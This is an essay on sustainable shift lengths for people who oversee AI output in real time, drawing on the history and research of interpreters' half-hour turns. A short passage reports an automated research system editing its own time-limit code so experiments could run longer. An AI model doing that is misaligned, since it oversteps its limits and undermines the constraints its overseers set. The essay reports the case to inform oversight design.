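# Designing sustainable shifts for people who monitor AI output in real time

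## What live monitors of AI output do, and what interpreters share with them

Live oversight means watching an AI system's outputs or actions as they happen, with the power to stop or correct them. The person who does this, a monitor, might fix machine-made captions during a broadcast or decide whether a software agent may delete a file. Employers have to decide how long one monitor should watch before a colleague takes over. Simultaneous interpreters, who speak a translation while the original speaker is still talking, usually hand over after 20 to 30 minutes. Whether monitors should do the same depends a good deal on how alike the two jobs are.

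### A caption corrector's first few minutes

*Real-time Correction for AI Captions and Speech*, a manual from the live-streaming company Clevercast, describes how a person corrects AI captions during a live stream, such as a conference. The corrector opens a link, types a name, presses Connect and looks for two green check marks, one for the incoming captions and one for the outgoing text. Once the speaker starts, video plays on one side of the screen and boxes appear on the other, each with a line or two of text from a speech recogniser. If each box holds a dozen words, a new one arrives every five or six seconds at an ordinary speaking pace.

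In the first minute, the recogniser might get a surname wrong. The corrector clicks on the box and types the right name, and the software offers to make the same replacement from then on. If the change is small (three characters or fewer, in a term of at least five), the software adds the replacement without asking, and the corrector has to notice and press Undo if it is a bad one. In the second minute, the speaker mentions a brand name that should stay the same in every language, and the corrector uses a keyboard shortcut to keep it unchanged. In the third, one word of a sentence ends up in the next box, and the corrector moves it back with another shortcut.

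The caption boxes change colour as the time left to correct them runs out. Green means plenty of time, orange means some, and red means the caption is about to go out. The box then turns grey and nobody can change it any more. When the organisers play music around the fourth minute, the corrector presses a pause button that keeps captions off the stream until the talking resumes. An event manager can follow the corrector's edits from another page of Clevercast's system and override the pause. The same text also feeds synthetic voices in other languages, so a wrong name that isn't corrected in time may be spoken aloud in several of them.

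The corrector has time for any of this only because the stream is delayed. Clevercast's *Introduction to live streams with AI closed captions and speech translations* puts the total delay at 60 to 120 seconds. Speech recognition, translation and the streaming protocol use part of that time, so the corrector has less. The delay moves every deadline back by the same amount, but captions still go out at the speaker's pace, and a corrector who spends twenty seconds on one hard sentence has three or four more boxes waiting.

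*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) describes a test in which 60 people, mostly students, used a similar editor in groups of three to correct the machine transcript of a ten-minute science video in real time. The video ran at 135 words a minute, and the transcript had a word error rate of 9.3%, or roughly 128 errors, one every five seconds. The groups reduced the rate to 6.2% on average, so about two thirds of the errors remained even with three people working on them.

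The editors rated their workload at 44 on the NASA Raw Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Fifteen people who only watched the video rated theirs at 13. More than half of the editors (33) said they could not follow the content at all. The comparison group had no captions and no errors to look for, so the study can't separate the effort of finding errors from the effort of fixing them. Ten minutes is also too short to learn much about fatigue.

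The balance between finding and fixing errors also depends on the recogniser's accuracy. If it got one word in a hundred wrong, an error would appear about every 45 seconds with the same speaker, and the corrector would spend most of the time reading correct text. Lower prevalence, meaning a smaller share of outputs with an error worth catching, can turn an editing job into a watching job even if the screen and job title stay the same.

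### Watching, approving and answering alerts

Correcting captions requires continuous watching because the monitor has to follow the whole stream. Supervising machine interpreting would too. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, defines machine interpreting as the real-time branch of speech translation, and reports that some systems come close to human interpreters on textual fidelity, but that users still have a much worse experience with them. A monitor who wanted to catch mistranslations would have to listen to the speaker and the machine at once, in two languages. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, name overload and exhaustion as human limits that machines do not share. That's true of the machine, but anyone who has to check its output takes on some of the exhaustion.

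Monitors who approve an AI agent's actions one by one face a different kind of time pressure. An agent takes a goal in plain language, makes a plan and carries it out through other software. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how builders let users require permission before consequential steps, such as deleting files. The agent waits for the answer, so a monitor who needs a minute can take one. The pressure comes from the delay because, as Passi and Singh point out, agents lose much of their practical value if someone has to review every action.

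Steps that a monitor should refuse can also look routine. Sakana AI, which introduced an automated research system in 2024, found in testing that when experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. On an approval screen, that edit would have looked like any other small code change.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg calls approval of outputs "human in the loop" and monitoring with the option to intervene "human on the loop".

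In the remaining kind of live oversight, software called an automated monitor watches the output and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a warning system that alerts overseers when key measures go out of bounds. The person on call may have nothing to do for long stretches and then have to understand a case without context, because they weren't following the stream when the alert came. They also depend on the software to detect the problem. *Using Generative-AI Speech-to-Text Output to Provide Automated Monitoring of Television Subtitles* (2026) describes a program that compares subtitles with a machine transcript of the speech, and concludes that the method still needs human oversight.

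Reviewing output after the fact is a different job from monitoring it live, and turn length matters much less. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers set agents a task, let them run without watching continuously, and then go through the outputs, traces and logs. A reviewer there can take a break without missing anything because the log doesn't change. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. In the captioning job, live oversight of a caption ends when its box turns grey.

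### The interpreting booth

Two interpreters sit side by side in a small soundproofed booth, usually at the back or side of a hall, with a window onto the speaker. Each has headphones, a microphone and a console, but only one interprets at a time. That person hears the speech through the headphones and says it in the other language a few seconds behind, and the people in the hall who need the translation listen on receivers. One unbroken period of interpreting is called a turn.

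The colleague beside them is also working: looking up terms, writing down figures and names (which are easy to lose), finding the right page of a document, and getting ready to take the microphone. Korybski, Figiel and colleagues compared human interpreting with two machine services at a live event in Warsaw in June 2025. Two EU-accredited interpreters worked as a pair in this way, for a programme that included a 40-minute lecture.

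Interpreters can't pause the speaker, who is addressing the whole room and normally doesn't hear the interpretation. An interpreter who stops to think has to hold the next sentences in memory, which fills up within seconds. Caption correctors have the same problem but more time, because the unfinished work stays on a screen and the deadline is further off. They can pause the captions, but the speaker carries on. Someone approving an agent's actions hardly has this problem, provided the agent waits for approval.

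The booth's division of roles carries over to monitoring fairly easily. The active monitor is currently responsible for the stream, and the support monitor sits beside them, helps, and takes the next turn. Live captioning often has two people already, though they divide the work differently. *How to implement live subtitling on TV* (2020) describes a respeaker, who repeats what the speaker says so that the system can turn it into text, and an editor, who corrects the text and broadcasts it. In Clevercast's *Live subtitling by professionals*, captioners usually work in pairs, and one can correct the other's captions. Both people are busy at the same time, so working in pairs does not by itself give either of them a rest. Some tools, such as movingimage's *AI Subtitle Editor*, support only one user, so a second monitor would have to watch the first one's screen.

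### Two reasons for catching fewer errors

To tell whether a monitor has become worse at spotting errors, we need both the hit rate (the share of real errors that the monitor catches) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that the monitor wrongly flags). If a monitor catches 80% of errors at the start of a turn and 60% half an hour later, that drop alone doesn't establish that the monitor has become worse at spotting them.

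Signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of such tasks, uses the two rates to separate two things. Sensitivity is how well a person tells errors from sound outputs. Response bias is how ready the person is to flag anything at all. In the theory's simplest form, every output leaves the monitor with an impression of how wrong it seems. The impressions from sound outputs form one bell curve, the impressions from errors form another of the same width further up the scale, and the two overlap. The monitor flags whatever lands above some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, and bias is the position of the threshold:

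- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A larger d′ means the monitor is better at telling outputs with errors from those without. When c is zero, the threshold lies midway between the two centres, and a higher c means the monitor is more reluctant to flag. The table uses invented numbers. In each case, the monitor sees 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain errors.

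| | Errors caught, of 100 | Sound outputs flagged, of 900 | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the turn | 80 (80%) | 90 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, with poorer discrimination | 60 (60%) | 220 (24.4%) | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Later, with more reluctance to flag | 60 (60%) | 28 (3.1%) | 2.12 | 0.81 |

The hit rate falls by 20 points in both of the later cases. When discrimination is poorer, the monitor's threshold hasn't moved, but errors and sound outputs have become harder to tell apart. False alarms more than double, and only 60 of the monitor's 280 flags are right. When the monitor is more reluctant to flag, they can still tell errors from sound outputs as well as before, but they have started to let doubtful cases go. Of their 88 flags, 60 are right, so a supervisor who looks only at the flags would see what seems to be an improvement.

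A monitor who has become worse at telling bad output from good probably needs a different remedy from one who has learned that stopping the stream annoys people. Rest might help the first monitor but may do little for the second, who might respond better to clearer instructions about when to step in. A team that records only the problems its monitors catch can't tell which of these cases it is dealing with.

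### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not cover working hours, breaks or fatigue.

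It also does not apply yet. The 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Technical standards could still add some detail, but the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management.

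The gap matters because an overseer may meet every formal requirement and still be too tired to oversee effectively. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on an earlier account in which effective oversight requires self-control, a condition that a fatigued person fails. They also warn that monitoring for long periods can be monotonous or stressful. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. That context includes the length of a turn, which the organisation running the system usually sets.

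### From the booth to the monitoring desk

Interpreters have a limit on turn length that could be useful to that organisation. Like caption correctors, they work at a pace somebody else sets, can't put the work off, and have to attend to what is coming in while dealing with what has just gone by. But an interpreter talks through almost the whole turn, while a monitor of a good system may go for minutes without touching a key. It isn't obvious which is harder to keep up, or whether a limit found in people who produce speech holds for people who mostly watch.

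## How interpreting settled on turns of about half an hour

Simultaneous interpreting had its first big test at the trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946, where interpreters worked turns of about an hour and a half. Their successors cut that to half an hour over the following decades, mostly through custom and negotiation. The profession was already recommending half-hour turns when researchers in Geneva tested them in the 1990s.

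### Ninety minutes at Nuremberg

The Nuremberg court worked in English, French, German and Russian. Waiting for an interpreter after every speech would have made the trial too slow, so the American delegation pushed for simultaneous interpreting, which the other delegations doubted was possible. Gaiba, in *Interpretation at the Nuremberg Trial*, describes a roster of 36 interpreters in three teams of twelve. Two teams came to court each day and alternated at the microphones every 90 minutes, while the third had the day off. Tusa and Tusa, in *The Nuremberg Trial*, also give a 90-minute shift.

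Interpreters talked for only part of those 90 minutes. Each language desk had three interpreters, who worked from different languages. At the Russian desk, one took English, one French and one German, and whoever worked from the speaker's language took the microphone. Peter Uiberall, who interpreted from German into English, recalls in Gaskin's *Eyewitnesses at Nuremberg* that interpreters sat through long periods when nobody spoke their language. His own post was busier, because the answers were nearly always in German. The pace was also slow. Tusa and Tusa report that the system kept up as long as speakers held to a hundred words a minute, well below the 135 in the caption-editing test by Kuhn and colleagues. A Nuremberg turn was longer than a modern one, but there was probably less to interpret per minute.

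Interpreters still broke down repeatedly in mid-session, and Alfred Steer, the administrative head of the language division, had to put in substitutes at once. He told Gaskin that the work was too nerve-racking for anyone to do day after day. At first he kept the standby interpreters in a nearby room where they couldn't hear the trial, and they complained bitterly about coming in cold. He then had sound lines run to the room so they could follow along. According to Tusa and Tusa, Léon Dostert, the chief interpreter, was hard on anyone he found there without headphones. The standby interpreters were therefore still partly working between turns.

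The proper rest came on the third day, although the witnesses disagree about this too. Steer remembered the third team having the day completely off, while Uiberall remembered it working upstairs, correcting the previous day's transcript word for word. Uiberall also said the interpreters had to fight for a third team because the personnel staff couldn't understand why they needed one.

At least one interpreter could work far longer than the roster required. Wolfe Frank, whom many thought the best of the interpreters, interpreted all of Hermann Göring's testimony into English on his own, for a total of twelve hours over more than one day. Dostert broke the shift system to allow it. But Frank was exceptional, and admiration for his performance doesn't measure how accurate it was towards the end.

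Staff turnover is weak evidence that the 90-minute turns were too long. Steer put it at more than 100% over the course of the trial, and some people did leave because of the strain or because they couldn't bear the subject matter. But many others, Gaiba explains, were on 90-day appointments and had to return to jobs in the United States, or left for permanent posts at new bodies such as the UN. Uiberall thought most departures were for ordinary reasons like these.

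Steer recalled that the court reporters in that courtroom, who took down every word, could not stand a whole session and stayed for only half an hour at a time. It is unclear whether interpreters later copied the reporters' half-hour turns.

### The monitors in the courtroom

The court also had "monitors", whose job was close to live oversight, except that they oversaw humans. Tusa and Tusa count three monitors to a team. According to Gaiba, they checked the accuracy of the interpretation, signalled speakers to slow down, and could request a recess to replace an interpreter who was failing. They had two buttons, one that lit a yellow lamp for "slow down" and one that lit a red lamp for "stop".

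Uiberall sometimes served as the monitor, a role he traced to mock trials in the courthouse attic, where the staff discovered that nobody can listen and talk at once above a certain speed. The monitor sat close to the German–English interpreter and had a separate sound channel in each ear. Uiberall said he listened less for the quality of the translation than for how the interpreter was speaking and whether the breathing showed trouble. One day a witness described cutting up seed potatoes. The interpreter could have translated Nietzsche, but he didn't know what "eyes" had to do with potatoes, and Uiberall heard him slowing down.

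Steer had a cruder method for Russian, which he barely knew. He listened to the original in one ear and the Russian in the other, and waited for words that sound alike in both languages. If the Russian word didn't follow within about eight seconds, he replaced the interpreter.

These monitors could often hear that an interpreter was struggling before the interpreter failed. Someone monitoring a machine interpreter gets less warning, since a synthetic voice can deliver a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one. At Nuremberg, reviewers also compared the recordings with the written record every day. An error the monitors missed could mislead people in court for an afternoon, but there was a fair chance it would be corrected before the transcript was printed.

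### Half an hour at the United Nations

Soon after leaving Nuremberg, the interpreter Haakon Chevalier joined Dostert in launching simultaneous interpreting at the UN, despite resistance from colleagues who preferred to wait for the speaker to finish. Sometime between then and the 1990s, the usual turn in conference interpreting fell to half an hour.

Shermet (2016) gives a staff interpreter's account of the modern arrangement in *United Nations Interpreters*. Most UN booths work in half-hour turns, "like most conference interpreters", but the Chinese booth changes over every 20 minutes. The Arabic booth keeps to the half hour, even though both booths have teams of three and work in two directions. This difference suggests that 30 minutes isn't simply the limit of what a trained person can sustain. Interpreting between Chinese and English may be harder, but Shermet doesn't offer that as the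 reason.

The written rules mostly cover staffing and working hours, not the length of turns. Freelance interpreters at the UN work under a 2019 agreement between the United Nations Common System Chief Executives Board for Coordination and AIIC, the International Association of Conference Interpreters. It requires at least two interpreters per booth and limits each interpreter to two assignments a day, each of two and a half to three hours, with at least an hour and a half between them. The clauses on team strength and workload don't specify a turn length. They refer to a 1974 report that established the normal workload, so the limits on the working day date back at least half a century.

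AIIC Italia's *Professional Standards* likewise state that members should not, as a general rule, work in a booth "without the availability of a colleague to relieve them". The working day is again two sessions of up to three hours, and the interpreters again decide for themselves when to change over.

In a three-hour session with half-hour turns, each member of a pair has three turns, or 90 minutes at the microphone. The Nuremberg teams also split the session in half, but in single turns of 90 minutes. Shorter turns therefore don't reduce how much each person interprets in a session. Weekly limits reduce the total workload. A UN job notice for Geneva, *Interpreter, Spanish (Temporary Job Opening) (2 posts)*, mentions up to seven meetings a week, usually of no more than three hours each. For someone working in a pair, that is up to about ten and a half hours of interpreting a week.

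The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added its own standard for conference interpreting, ISO 23155:2022. Clause 4.3 of the standard, *Interpreting services* (2022), covers "Team strength and working hours in simultaneous interpreting", and an annex covers team strength in more detail. The annex is informative, which in ISO's terms means it gives guidance, not requirements. According to the trade publication Slator, the standard draws substantially on AIIC's knowledge and experience. It makes the profession's customs more official but is hardly an independent check on them.

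Remote work is the main reason for making turns shorter than half an hour. In a controlled experiment reported in *Remote interpreting*, Moser-Mercer (2005) found that interpreters tired significantly faster when they worked away from the conference room. The Slator article calls for shorter hours and more or longer breaks. By Moser-Mercer's account, the UN first experimented with remote interpreting in 1978, but the formal rules have been slow to set numerical limits for it. In the 2019 agreement, the UN bodies and AIIC left the subject for further review and consultation.

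### Courts and sign language

American Sign Language (ASL) interpreters adopted teams earlier and with less argument than court interpreters did. The Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf (1996) already presented teams as the way for interpreters to "function at their best", in a paper its standards committee wrote between 1993 and 1995. The current standard for ASL interpreters is to switch every 30 minutes, according to the US National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT, 2026).

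Courts are less consistent. NAJIT's 2026 guidelines call for a team whenever a legal proceeding may involve more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, or more than 60 minutes of consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter speaks after the speaker pauses. Within the team, NAJIT suggests switching sooner, "every 15 to 20 minutes". Its previous position paper, *Team Interpreting in Court-Related Proceedings*, written by two court interpreters in 2020, gave 20 to 30 minutes.

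The 2026 guidelines include a model letter for requesting breaks from the judge when a court can find only one interpreter. The request is for 10 minutes after every 30 minutes of active interpreting, which gives a lone interpreter a quarter of the time off. An interpreter in a pair is away from the microphone half the time, but spends much of that time helping the colleague who is speaking.

| Setting | Length of a turn | Crew |
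|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg, 1945–46 (Gaiba) | 90 minutes | Three teams of twelve, one off each day |
| UN staff booths (Shermet) | 30 minutes; Chinese booth 20 | Two; Arabic and Chinese booths three |
| UN freelances (CEB) | None set | At least two per booth; three in some |
| US courts, 2020 (NAJIT) | 20 to 30 minutes | A team for most proceedings over 30 minutes |
| US courts, 2026 (NAJIT) | 15 to 20 minutes suggested | A team above 30 minutes simultaneous or 60 consecutive |
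| American Sign Language (NAJIT) | 30 minutes | Usually two |

### Why half an hour

Almost everybody gives fatigue as the reason for half-hour turns. AIIC Italia bases its crew sizes on the physical and mental fatigue that comes from sustained concentration. The UN office in Nairobi (UNON) tells clients in *Requesting interpretation services* (2025) that the work involves a high level of stress and fatigue. Steer is perhaps the most persuasive source, because he had to find and test the interpreters, and a smaller roster would have made his job easier. But fatigue only explains why there should be some limit, not why it should be 30 minutes instead of 20 or 45.

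Accuracy is a separate argument, and in court it mainly supports having a second interpreter in the room. NAJIT's *Standards for Team Interpreting* (2018) quotes an interpreter as saying, "usually when we make mistakes, we're the only ones who will know." A colleague who is listening can catch the mistake and get the record corrected, whether the two swap every half hour or every hour.

Preparation also affects crew size. The UN agreement recommends more interpreters when delegates will read out many written statements, or when a technical subject requires a lot of reading during the session. Shermet mentions speeches that reach the booth a few minutes before the speaker starts, or while the speaker is already talking, and someone has to be free to read them.

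In the UN's English booth, one interpreter covers Spanish and the other Russian, and the French booth has the same split. The Spanish speaker in the English booth works the same half hour as the Russian speaker in the French booth, so the two people at the microphones can handle both languages between them even if their colleagues have stepped out. This works only if both booths change over together, which is much easier at fixed times on the clock. A half hour is more convenient for this than 25 or 35 minutes, and I suspect that convenience is part of why it has lasted.

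Interpreters also have an interest in larger teams, since a minimum of two per booth means twice as many paid interpreters as a minimum of one. AIIC Italia's standards list team strength beside pay and social security among the terms the association negotiates, and UNON says it devised its minimum conditions in cooperation with AIIC. This doesn't make the rule wrong, and the UN bodies signed the agreement even though they pay for the second interpreter. But it does mean that the AIIC rules, the UN agreement and the ISO standard shouldn't count as three independent findings.

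### What NAJIT's claim rests on

NAJIT's 2020 paper states the half-hour rule in its strongest form. It says mental fatigue sets in after about 30 minutes of simultaneous interpreting and causes a significant loss of accuracy, "regardless of how experienced or talented the interpreter may be". If this were well established, any employer would have a strong reason to copy the limit, including one whose staff monitor AI output.

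NAJIT gives no source for the claim. A few lines later, the paper mentions a 1998 pilot study from the University of Geneva, but the footnote leads to a book chapter by the interpreting researcher Daniel Gile, and the study appears only in the reference list. NAJIT also draws a different conclusion from the study, that interpreters become unreliable judges of their own output as time on task increases. That may well be important, but it doesn't show that accuracy drops at 30 minutes, let alone that it drops for everyone. To show that skill makes no difference, researchers would have to compare interpreters of different skill over the same turn.

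The paper is also inconsistent about the number. On the next page, again citing Gile, it says that 30 to 60 minutes of continuous interpreting "may produce significant cognitive fatigue", depending on the subject and the speed. An employer could use that sentence to defend turns of nearly an hour.

NAJIT dropped the line about experience and talent from its 2026 guidelines, and this time it listed the basis for its thresholds in a note. The note cites two AIIC documents, a fact sheet from a consortium of sign language educators, Gile's chapter, the Geneva pilot study, and "New Study on Fatigue Confirms Need for Working in Teams", a 1997 article in NAJIT's own publication *Proteus*. Half of these sources are professional bodies' own guidance. The word "Confirms" in the *Proteus* title implies that people already believed interpreters needed to work in teams. The Geneva researchers also already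 took about 30 minutes as the recommended turn when they set out to study what happened to interpreters who kept going.

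## Experiments on interpreters' accuracy over a turn

In a study published in 1998, the Geneva researchers Barbara Moser-Mercer, Alexander Künzli and Marina Korac had interpreters work past the usual half hour and counted their errors. Errors of meaning became more common after about 30 minutes. The study is the main experimental support for NAJIT's half-hour rule, but it had only five interpreters and the researchers called it a pilot. Later studies have mostly tested something slightly different, and one found no rise in omissions.

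### Five interpreters past the half hour

Counting an interpreter's errors is hard because interpreters leave some things out on purpose. A good interpreter shortens a wordy sentence without losing its meaning, and a judge comparing transcripts word by word would count that as a mistake.

The Geneva scale separates errors of meaning from errors of form. Moser-Mercer, who used it again in 1999, ranks the meaning errors from most to least serious: saying the opposite of what the speaker said, giving a wrong meaning, talking nonsense, losing a nuance, and leaving something out. Errors of form include bad grammar, awkward style, odd intonation and hesitations. If a delegate says that a committee narrowly rejected a budget, an interpreter who says "approved" makes one of the most serious errors, while one who drops "narrowly" makes a mild one.

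In her 2005 account of the pilot, Moser-Mercer explains that the decline came mostly from meaning errors, while grammar, style and intonation did not change significantly. She writes that errors rose "past the 30 minute mark on average".

An average of 30 minutes could describe very different groups. It would be the same if all five interpreters began to lose accuracy at 30 minutes or if they began at 15, 20, 30, 40 and 45 minutes. In the second case, a half-hour turn would be too long for two of them and shorter than necessary for another two. Anyone who sets a rota needs to know the spread, and a sample of five is too small to show it.

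A simple count of who got worse can't rule out luck either. If each interpreter were equally likely to do better or worse after half an hour, all five would still change in the same direction one time in 16, which is more often than the one in 20 that researchers usually accept. Grammar may have held up, as the study found, or it may have got slightly worse and the study was too small to detect it.

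The team also measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. According to Korpal's *Interpreting as a Stressful Activity* (2016), they concluded that long turns may raise stress as well as harm quality. Korpal calls the experiment valuable but warns against generalising from five people to the whole profession.

### Two French booths in 1999

Moser-Mercer's remote interpreting experiment had only one more interpreter, but a better design. During a three-day International Telecommunication Union meeting in Geneva in April 1999, the researchers set up a second French booth at the university and connected it to the meeting by video. Interpreters there watched a 15-inch monitor that showed the whole room, with the speaker in an inset. Six interpreters rotated between the two booths, so the researchers could compare each interpreter's remote and on-site work. Delegates could listen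 to either booth.

The team recorded both booths and took a sample every 12 minutes. Two conference interpreters with five years' experience scored the transcripts independently, and their scores agreed closely (0.89 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Five of the six interpreters did worse remotely. The t-value, which is the average difference divided by its standard error (an estimate of how much that average could vary by chance), was 2.77. With six people, t has to exceed 2.57 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the result was only just significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from these figures, runs from about 7% to about 193% of the measured difference, so the harm from working remotely could be nearly twice what the experiment suggested, or very small.

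Another problem is that a technical fault lost the live recordings from the first morning. Moser-Mercer compares "quality score totals" for each interpreter, but doesn't say whether she adjusted them for the lost session. If she didn't, part of the difference could be due to the judges having fewer live samples in which to find errors.

The timing of the decline is even less certain. Moser-Mercer reports that errors began to rise 15 to 18 minutes into a remote turn, while quality stayed level throughout a live one. But the samples were taken 12 minutes apart, which is too far apart to time the change that precisely. If they were taken at the start, at 12 minutes and at 24 minutes, a decline that first appeared in the last sample could have begun at any point between 12 and 24 minutes. The published charts also combine the middle and end of each turn, and the t value compares remote with live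 work overall, rather than early with late parts of a turn.

The live half of the experiment is limited in a different way, because the interpreters worked only their normal half-hour turns. Quality stayed level, but it would have done so whether they could have continued for another five minutes or another half hour. Moser-Mercer nevertheless takes the level quality as confirmation that a 30-minute turn "corresponds largely to an interpreter's normal work span".

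Some of the remote interpreters' tiredness may also have come from learning a new way to work. Moser-Mercer thinks that experts in an unfamiliar setting work partly like novices, because their habits no longer fit. People who interpret remotely every week might last longer than her six interpreters did, although current platforms have their own distractions. Chmiel et al. (2025), in *The impact of remote interpreting settings on interpreter experience and performance*, mention chat channels, microphone settings and handover as sources of stress and poor concentration.

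### Stress hormones didn't follow the errors

In the 1999 experiment, the French interpreters made more errors remotely, but their cortisol was much the same in both booths. They reported somewhat more anxiety at the remote site, but the difference wasn't significant. The Spanish interpreters, who worked in the conference room throughout, had the highest levels of both cortisol and anxiety. These results don't support using a saliva test for cortisol to find out when people need a break.

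According to Korpal's review, the experiment showed that remote interpreting was more stressful. The interpreters' own reports tend to support this, but the hormone measurements don't.

A stress response may even help. Korpal describes a 1994 study by Klonowicz, who found that interpreters' heart rate and blood pressure rose in a "mobilization wave" and argued that this prepares them for a hard task. A racing heart at the start of a turn could therefore be a sign of readiness rather than fatigue.

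Interpreters' descriptions of remote work may be more useful to designers of monitoring jobs. In a second 2005 paper, Moser-Mercer quotes a participant in a European Parliament test who gradually lost the sense of being in the meeting while getting tired: "An agent became a viewer." In the same test, interpreters who felt more involved in the meeting found it easier to concentrate (correlation 0.55). Both ratings came from the same questionnaire, so a bad day could have lowered both. Still, a monitor is a viewer from the start and might find it hard to concentrate for the same reason.

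### How a dense sentence causes a later error

Moser-Mercer attributes the early tiredness to remote interpreters spending more effort on following the meeting, which leaves less for everything else. This explanation assumes that people have a limited supply of mental effort, an idea Daniel Gile turned into a model.

Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, divides the work into three "efforts". Listening covers hearing and understanding the speaker, memory covers holding on to what the speaker said until the interpreter has dealt with it, and production covers saying it in the other language. The interpreter also has to coordinate the three:

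total effort needed = listening + memory + production + coordination

Gile means that adding one kind of effort usually leaves less for the others, not that the efforts follow strict arithmetic. His "tightrope hypothesis" is that interpreters work close to their limit most of the time, so a small extra demand can make them lose something.

Suppose an interpreter is working from English into French and the speaker says, "The Pacific Islands Development Commission approved the loan. Cliff voted against it." Gile found in an earlier study that interpreters often failed on both names, but the sentences and the numbers below are invented. The French for the first name, *Commission de développement des îles du Pacifique*, reverses the English word order, so the interpreter has to wait for the speaker to say "Commission" before starting the name in French.

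| What the interpreter is doing | Listening | Memory | Production | Coordination | Total needed (100 available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting an ordinary sentence | 35 | 15 | 35 | 10 | 95 |
| Waiting for the end of the Commission's name | 40 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| Saying the name in French while "Cliff voted against it" arrives | 35 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 120 |

By the last row, the interpreter is 20 units short. If the interpreter gives the long name all the effort it needs, less remains for listening, and the single syllable "Cliff" can't be guessed from the rest of its sentence. The audience hears the Commission's name in perfect French, then hears that somebody voted against the loan, but not who. The dense sentence has caused an error in the easy sentence after it.

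Gile tested the tightrope hypothesis on ten professionals, nine of whom had at least 15 years' experience. They interpreted a 100-second answer that Kodak's new chief executive gave at a press conference, then immediately interpreted it again. Gile counted only flagrant errors and omissions and asked at least two other interpreters to confirm them.

Gile studied interpreters who interpreted the same speech twice. On the first attempt, each made between four and nine errors. Three of them, for example, turned "the imaging side of Kodak" into "Kodak's image". Of the 17 passages that at least one interpreter got wrong, eight caused errors for only one or two people, so those eight probably weren't hard in themselves. On the second attempt, six of the nine interpreters whose recordings Gile could check made at least one error in a passage they had got right a minute or two earlier.

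He thinks the most likely reason is that the interpreters were so close to their limit that a brief lapse was enough to cause an error. They may also have cared less the second time, when they had no audience and nothing new to say. But that wouldn't explain the scattered errors on the first attempt, which fit his hypothesis well.

The evidence for delayed errors is weaker. In a 1996 thesis, Martin Granacher looked for them in students' interpreting and thought he had found several. Gile considers the experiment too loose to support firm conclusions, and the students' recollections didn't clearly back up Granacher's explanations.

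The model doesn't include time on task. Gile's interpreters made their errors in under two minutes, in the first half of a working day, after a turn or two to warm up. To explain fatigue, we have to add an assumption, such as that the supply of effort shrinks over a turn. If it fell from 100 to 90, an interpreter who needs 95 for an ordinary sentence would start losing parts of it, while someone whose job needs only 60 wouldn't lose anything.

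### Why tired interpreting can still sound right

Practice makes some parts of interpreting automatic, probably including grammar. A fluent French speaker doesn't have to work out where the adjective goes. But Gile points out that memory can't become automatic because its contents keep changing. An interpreter can't learn through practice who voted against a loan, for example. When interpreters run short of mental capacity, they can still form grammatical sentences from whatever they have retained.

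This is one way to explain why meaning suffered in the pilot but grammar didn't. Those results fit less easily with Moser-Mercer's account of remote work, in which the effort of following the meeting takes resources from "notably production", since that might lead us to expect clumsy sentences. Her account fits them better if production includes deciding what to say as well as putting it into grammatical French.

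Listeners who don't understand the original have little chance of noticing when an interpreter leaves something out. The interpreting researcher Kilian Seeber told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that in his team's studies of poor sound, the interpretation was missing content but didn't necessarily sound wrong or have stylistic faults. The interpreters worked for only 40 minutes in total, with a 15-minute break after every 10 minutes, so the losses had more to do with bad sound than with long turns. But the results suggest that interpreters under strain can omit content even when their delivery still sounds good.

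A monitor who listened to an interpreter's breathing and pace, as Peter Uiberall did at Nuremberg, would notice obvious strain but would miss a clause left out without faltering.

### Whether interpreters notice their own decline

Interpreters usually decide among themselves when to switch, which works well only if they can tell that their performance is getting worse. The Geneva pilot is the usual source for the claim that their judgement of this becomes unreliable. NAJIT's 2020 paper repeats that claim and lists self-monitoring among the first abilities to fail when interpreters are tired.

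A plausible reason, based on Gile's model, is that interpreters use the same working memory to check what they are saying and to hold what the speaker has just said. Checking is also the part of the job they can skip without leaving a silence.

Even a rested interpreter would fail to notice some of their own errors. An interpreter who says "approved" instead of "rejected" may hear the slip and correct it, but one who never took in the name "Cliff" has nothing to compare the French sentence with and may believe it was complete. Similarly, a caption corrector who misses a wrong name doesn't know they missed it, so asking them how the last ten minutes went won't reveal the error.

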